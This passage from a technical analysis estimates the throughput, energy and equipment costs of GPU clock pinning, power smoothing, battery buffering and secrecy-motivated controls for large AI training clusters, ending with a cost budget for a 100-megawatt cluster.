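Pinning the clock usually means lowering it. In the earlier example, the operator had to lower the frequency by 6 percent to keep the heaviest workload within the GPU's power limit. If 70 percent of a training step's time depends on the clock and the rest on memory and the network, the step takes 4.5 percent longer and throughput falls by 4.3 percent.

A lower clock can save energy. Afzal and colleagues measured four kinds of NVIDIA GPU at different frequencies and found that power rises steadily up to a certain frequency, f_t, and faster after that. They describe power above that point as

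W(f) = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − f_t)²

W₀ is the power the GPU draws regardless of frequency, and a₁ and a₂ are constants fitted to the measurements. At a very low frequency, the GPU wastes energy because it pays for W₀ over a longer time, and at a very high one the squared term dominates. If speed is proportional to frequency, the energy per calculation is lowest at

f* = √(f_t² + W₀/a₂)

(Afzal and colleagues use a shorter approximation that leaves out f_t².)

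Suppose a GPU has a top frequency of 1.98 GHz, with W₀ = 120 W, a₁ = 150 W/GHz, a₂ = 200 W/GHz² and f_t = 1.2 GHz. Its most efficient frequency is 1.43 GHz. Compared with the top frequency, running there uses 11 percent less energy per calculation but makes the GPU 28 percent slower. Few owners of a training cluster would accept that slowdown, so the most efficient frequency is a poor guide for choosing a fixed clock frequency.

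Afzal and colleagues ran molecular simulations and a stress test, not AI training, so their best frequencies may not apply to training. They found that lowering the clock generally saved energy more effectively than lowering the power limit. A fixed clock is also better for security, because a GPU at its power limit changes its clock with the workload.

### Why the slowest GPU sets the pace

In synchronous training, the GPUs wait for one another at every step, so slowing one GPU slows the entire job. Ardestani and colleagues point out that the other GPUs draw less power while they wait.

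An operator who needs to cut power should therefore spread the cut evenly. Suppose a job on 10,000 GPUs must cut 100 kilowatts. Meta's measurement suggests that a 60-watt change in a GPU's power changes its speed by about 2.5 percent. At that rate, taking 10 watts from every GPU would slow the job by about 0.4 percent. Taking 100 watts from each of 1,000 GPUs would slow it by about 4 percent, because the other 9,000 would have to wait for them at every step.

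Random differences between GPUs have the same effect. Each step takes as long as the slowest GPU, and the more GPUs there are, the further the slowest is likely to be from the average. The table gives the expected slowdown if step times vary independently and follow a bell curve, with the same average for every GPU and a standard deviation of 1 percent of that average.

| GPUs in the job | Expected slowdown |
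|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 percent |
| 100 | 2.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 3.2 percent |
| 10,000 | 3.9 percent |
| 100,000 | 4.4 percent |

The slowdown increases very gradually with the number of GPUs, N, roughly as √(2 ln N), but in direct proportion to the variation. With a standard deviation of 2 percent, the 10,000-GPU job would lose nearly 8 percent.

The slowdown also depends on how the noise is distributed. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so among 10,000 GPUs a few will be unusually slow. If the firmware instead picks step times uniformly from a fixed range, no GPU can take longer than the top of that range. A uniform distribution with the same 1 percent standard deviation extends 1.7 percent either side of the average, so the job would lose at most 1.7 percent, however many GPUs it used.

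Pinning every GPU to the frequency that the slowest can sustain can also leave a synchronous job almost as fast as before, because the job already runs at the slowest GPU's pace. Chips differ in efficiency, and under the same power limit a less efficient chip has to run at a lower clock. If the chips' speeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1 percent, the slowest of 10,000 is nearly 4 percent below the average.

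### When does random noise average out?

Fast noise slows a training job less than slow noise does, because a GPU that briefly gets a low clock will probably get a higher one soon afterward. If the firmware picks a new clock frequency M times between exchanges of results, the standard deviation of the GPU's average speed falls by a factor of √M. This kind of averaging also helps a listener remove the noise.

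But the noise also lowers the average clock speed, because a GPU can't run above its maximum clock and firmware can only vary the speed downward from there. If the firmware picks frequencies at random between the maximum and 20 percent below it, the average is 10 percent below the maximum. A job whose speed depends entirely on the clock then loses at least 10 percent of its speed. The table shows the calculated loss for 10,000 GPUs.

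| New frequency | GPUs wait for one another | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Once a second, separately on each GPU | Once a second | 20 percent |
| Every millisecond, separately on each GPU | Once a second | 11 percent |
| Every millisecond, separately on each GPU | Every 10 milliseconds in groups of eight, and all together once a second | 13 percent |
| Same sequence on every GPU | Any interval | About 10 percent |

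In the first row, at least one GPU almost always draws a frequency near the bottom of the range, and all the others have to wait for it. In the second row, each GPU's speed is averaged over 1,000 frequencies, so even the slowest GPU is only about 0.7 percent slower than the average.

The third row is more realistic for large models. Training software often splits one layer's calculations across several GPUs, which must exchange results many times in each step. Noise can average out only between those exchanges. With ten frequencies in each 10-millisecond interval, the slowest GPU in a group of eight is typically about 2.6 percent behind.

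A shared sequence avoids the waiting but not the average slowdown, and it has the security weaknesses described earlier. Making power follow a random target would probably slow training even more. Maya, which does this, made programs take 47 percent longer on ordinary processors, reducing throughput by about a third.

### How much energy does power smoothing burn?

Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90 percent floor on their H100 recording and found that it increased energy use by 10.5 percent. This is the best available estimate for a real training pattern.

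A lower power floor adds less energy overhead. If the GPUs alternated between full power and idling at a seventh of it, they would have to idle about 12 percent of the time to produce the 10.5 percent overhead. For the same pattern, a 65 percent floor would add 7 percent and a 50 percent floor 5 percent. These figures are rough because the real recording is less regular.

SemiAnalysis estimates that filling the dips in power with useless work costs a gigawatt cluster tens of millions of dollars a year in energy. This is consistent with the simulation's 10.5 percent figure. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a continuous gigawatt costs $876 million a year, and 10.5 percent of that is $92 million.

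GPU smoothing should have little effect on speed during steady training if the stop delay is longer than the pauses between calculations, but it slows each start. Suppose a 100-megawatt cluster idles at 30 megawatts and must stay within Southern Company's limit of 20 megawatts per minute. Reaching full power takes 3.5 minutes. If the GPUs do half their normal work during that time, each start loses 105 seconds of training. A job that restarts every three hours would lose about 1 percent of its throughput, and one that restarts once a day would lose about 0.1 percent.

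Software fillers compete with training for the GPU. Choukse and colleagues found that Firefly slowed training by less than 5 percent. To handle power readings every millisecond, it also used many CPU cores and some of the bandwidth between the CPU and GPU. That could become a problem as training jobs do more of their work on the CPU. Ardestani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3 percent with Meta's filler, which doesn't need those readings.

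Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a third design, which periodically sends the GPU a tiny, low-priority task and measures how long it takes to finish. On a busy GPU the task has to wait behind the training, so the filler stops when the wait is long. Oracle says this fills the dips in power without slowing the training job. Given the results from Meta and Firefly, an operator should allow for a loss of a few percent until it has tested the filler on its own jobs.

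The GB200's built-in feature also wears out with use. According to Choukse and colleagues, the wear depends on how often the feature operates and how much extra energy it burns. An operator who raised the floor from 65 to 90 percent for secrecy would therefore shorten the feature's life and use more energy.

### Is storage cheaper than burning energy?

Storage returns most of the energy it absorbs, but the equipment costs more. Parts for the 10-kilowatt EasyRider prototype cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. Jensen and colleagues calculate that at the same price per watt, a unit for a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25 percent of the rack's estimated $3.7 million price. Their second paper, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, gives the same parts cost. That figure excludes labor, installation and floor space, but the battery accounted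 for much of the cost and was bigger than necessary, and mass production should be cheaper.

Choukse and colleagues rate the cost of rack storage as "high" and that of GPU smoothing as "low". Their storage rating partly reflects the very high cost of capacitors large enough to cover the start and end of a job. Jensen and colleagues use a battery, which stores energy much more cheaply, so the two groups disagree less than it seems.

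Two kinds of loss add to the electricity bill, and the first is in the battery. In the aging model for the H100 recording, the prototype's battery charged or discharged at an average of about 370 watts. If it wasted 10 percent of the energy it stored, it would lose about 19 watts, or 0.2 percent of the 10-kilowatt rating. With the more demanding recording, it would lose about 1 percent of the rating.

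The second loss could be larger, because all of the rack's power passes through EasyRider's voltage regulator, and a regulator that is 98 percent efficient wastes 2 percent of it. This loss isn't extra if the unit replaces a regulator that the rack needed anyway, but if the unit is an additional stage, its regulator probably wastes more power than the battery.

Jensen and colleagues also compared EasyRider with a software filler on two old Titan X GPUs and found that EasyRider used 19 percent less energy. That figure overstates the saving for a large job, because the filler spent about 41 seconds raising the GPUs' power before training began. This mattered in a short test but would hardly matter over several weeks.

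Battery wear is modest. The battery is predicted to last at least ten years, longer than two generations of GPUs, though a slower filter would shorten its life.

The controls may offset some of their cost by lowering peak demand, which fell by 30 percent in NVIDIA's GB300 test. Whether this lets operators install more GPUs depends on how long the peaks last, because circuit breakers tolerate brief overloads. According to Ardestani and colleagues, one of Meta's distribution panels can carry 10 percent over its rated load for 17 minutes, and 40 percent over for a minute. Meta already plans around average power for this reason, so removing peaks that last a fraction of a second would free little capacity there. Removing them could still save money where a utility charges for short peaks.

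### A budget for a 100-megawatt cluster

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Jensen and colleagues use, electricity for a cluster that draws 100 megawatts on average costs $88 million a year. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts and costs $3.7 million, the cluster has about 770 racks, which together cost $2.8 billion, or $570 million a year over five years. Electricity and racks together cost about $657 million a year, before buildings, networks and staff. Losing 1 percent of throughput therefore wastes $6.6 million a year, while using 1 percent more electricity costs $0.9 million.

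The first table covers what the utility's limits might require. All amounts are in millions of dollars per year.

| Grid control | Lost throughput | Energy | Equipment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU smoothing with a 90 percent floor | Little | 9.2 | Comes with the GPU | Energy simulated |
| Gradual ramp at each start | 0.8 to 6.4 | Negligible | None | Calculated |
| EasyRider batteries instead of the high floor | None | 0.2 to 2.6 | 7.0 | Prototype's parts cost; losses calculated |

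An operator would need the gradual ramp and either the high floor or the batteries. The total is $10 million to $16 million a year with the floor and $8 million to $16 million with the batteries. The two options cost about the same because the batteries' purchase price, spread over five years, nearly cancels the savings on energy. Using the batteries for ten years would halve the annual equipment cost and make them clearly cheaper. Part of the equipment cost may be unavoidable, since NVIDIA builds power smoothing into the GB300 racks.

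The second table lists what an operator might add for secrecy, again in millions of dollars per year.

| Secrecy control | Lost throughput | Energy | Equipment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fan speed, liquid-cooled racks | None | 0.1 to 1.6 | None | Calculated from planned fan power |
| Power floor raised from 65 to 90 percent | None | 3.1 | Faster wear | Calculated from the simulation |
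| Slower battery filter | None | Probably under 1 | Earlier battery replacement | Calculated |
| Fixed power limits | 13 | None | None | Meta's gain from changing limits |
| Pinned clock | 0 to 28 | Small saving | None | Calculated |
| Random clock over a 20 percent range | 66 or more | Some saving | None | Calculated |

The first three controls together would add less than $6 million a year, under 1 percent of the cluster's cost. The cost of the raised floor is due to secrecy only if the utility would have accepted 65 percent. Blocking commands, restricting accounts and taping over lights take staff time but don't slow training.

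The cost of a pinned clock is the most uncertain entry. It is close to zero if the slowest GPU already limits the job to the pinned speed, and $28 million if every GPU could otherwise have run 6 percent faster. An operator can measure it by running the same training job for an hour with the lock and an hour without it.

If the servers were air-cooled instead, with fans drawing 6 percent of server power, locking the fans slightly above their usual speed would cost about $1.1 million a year. Raising them from 60 percent speed to full speed would cost $19 million.

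The energy figures also assume that 100 megawatts is the cluster's average draw. Newkirk and colleagues found that eight-GPU H100 servers drew on average no more than 76 percent of their rated 10.2 kilowatts, even in demanding training runs. If 100 megawatts were the cluster's rated power instead, most of the energy figures would be about a quarter lower.

At a site that has reached its power limit, extra fan power costs much more than the electricity itself, because it leaves less power for GPUs. The highest fan estimate for liquid-cooled racks, 1.9 percent, would cost about $12 million a year in lost training instead of $1.6 million in electricity. The operator can avoid most of this by locking the fans at the speed they already reach under full load, since the site's power plan has to allow for that speed. Burning energy during dips doesn't reduce the number of GPUs the site can run, because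 it happens when the cluster is drawing less than its peak.
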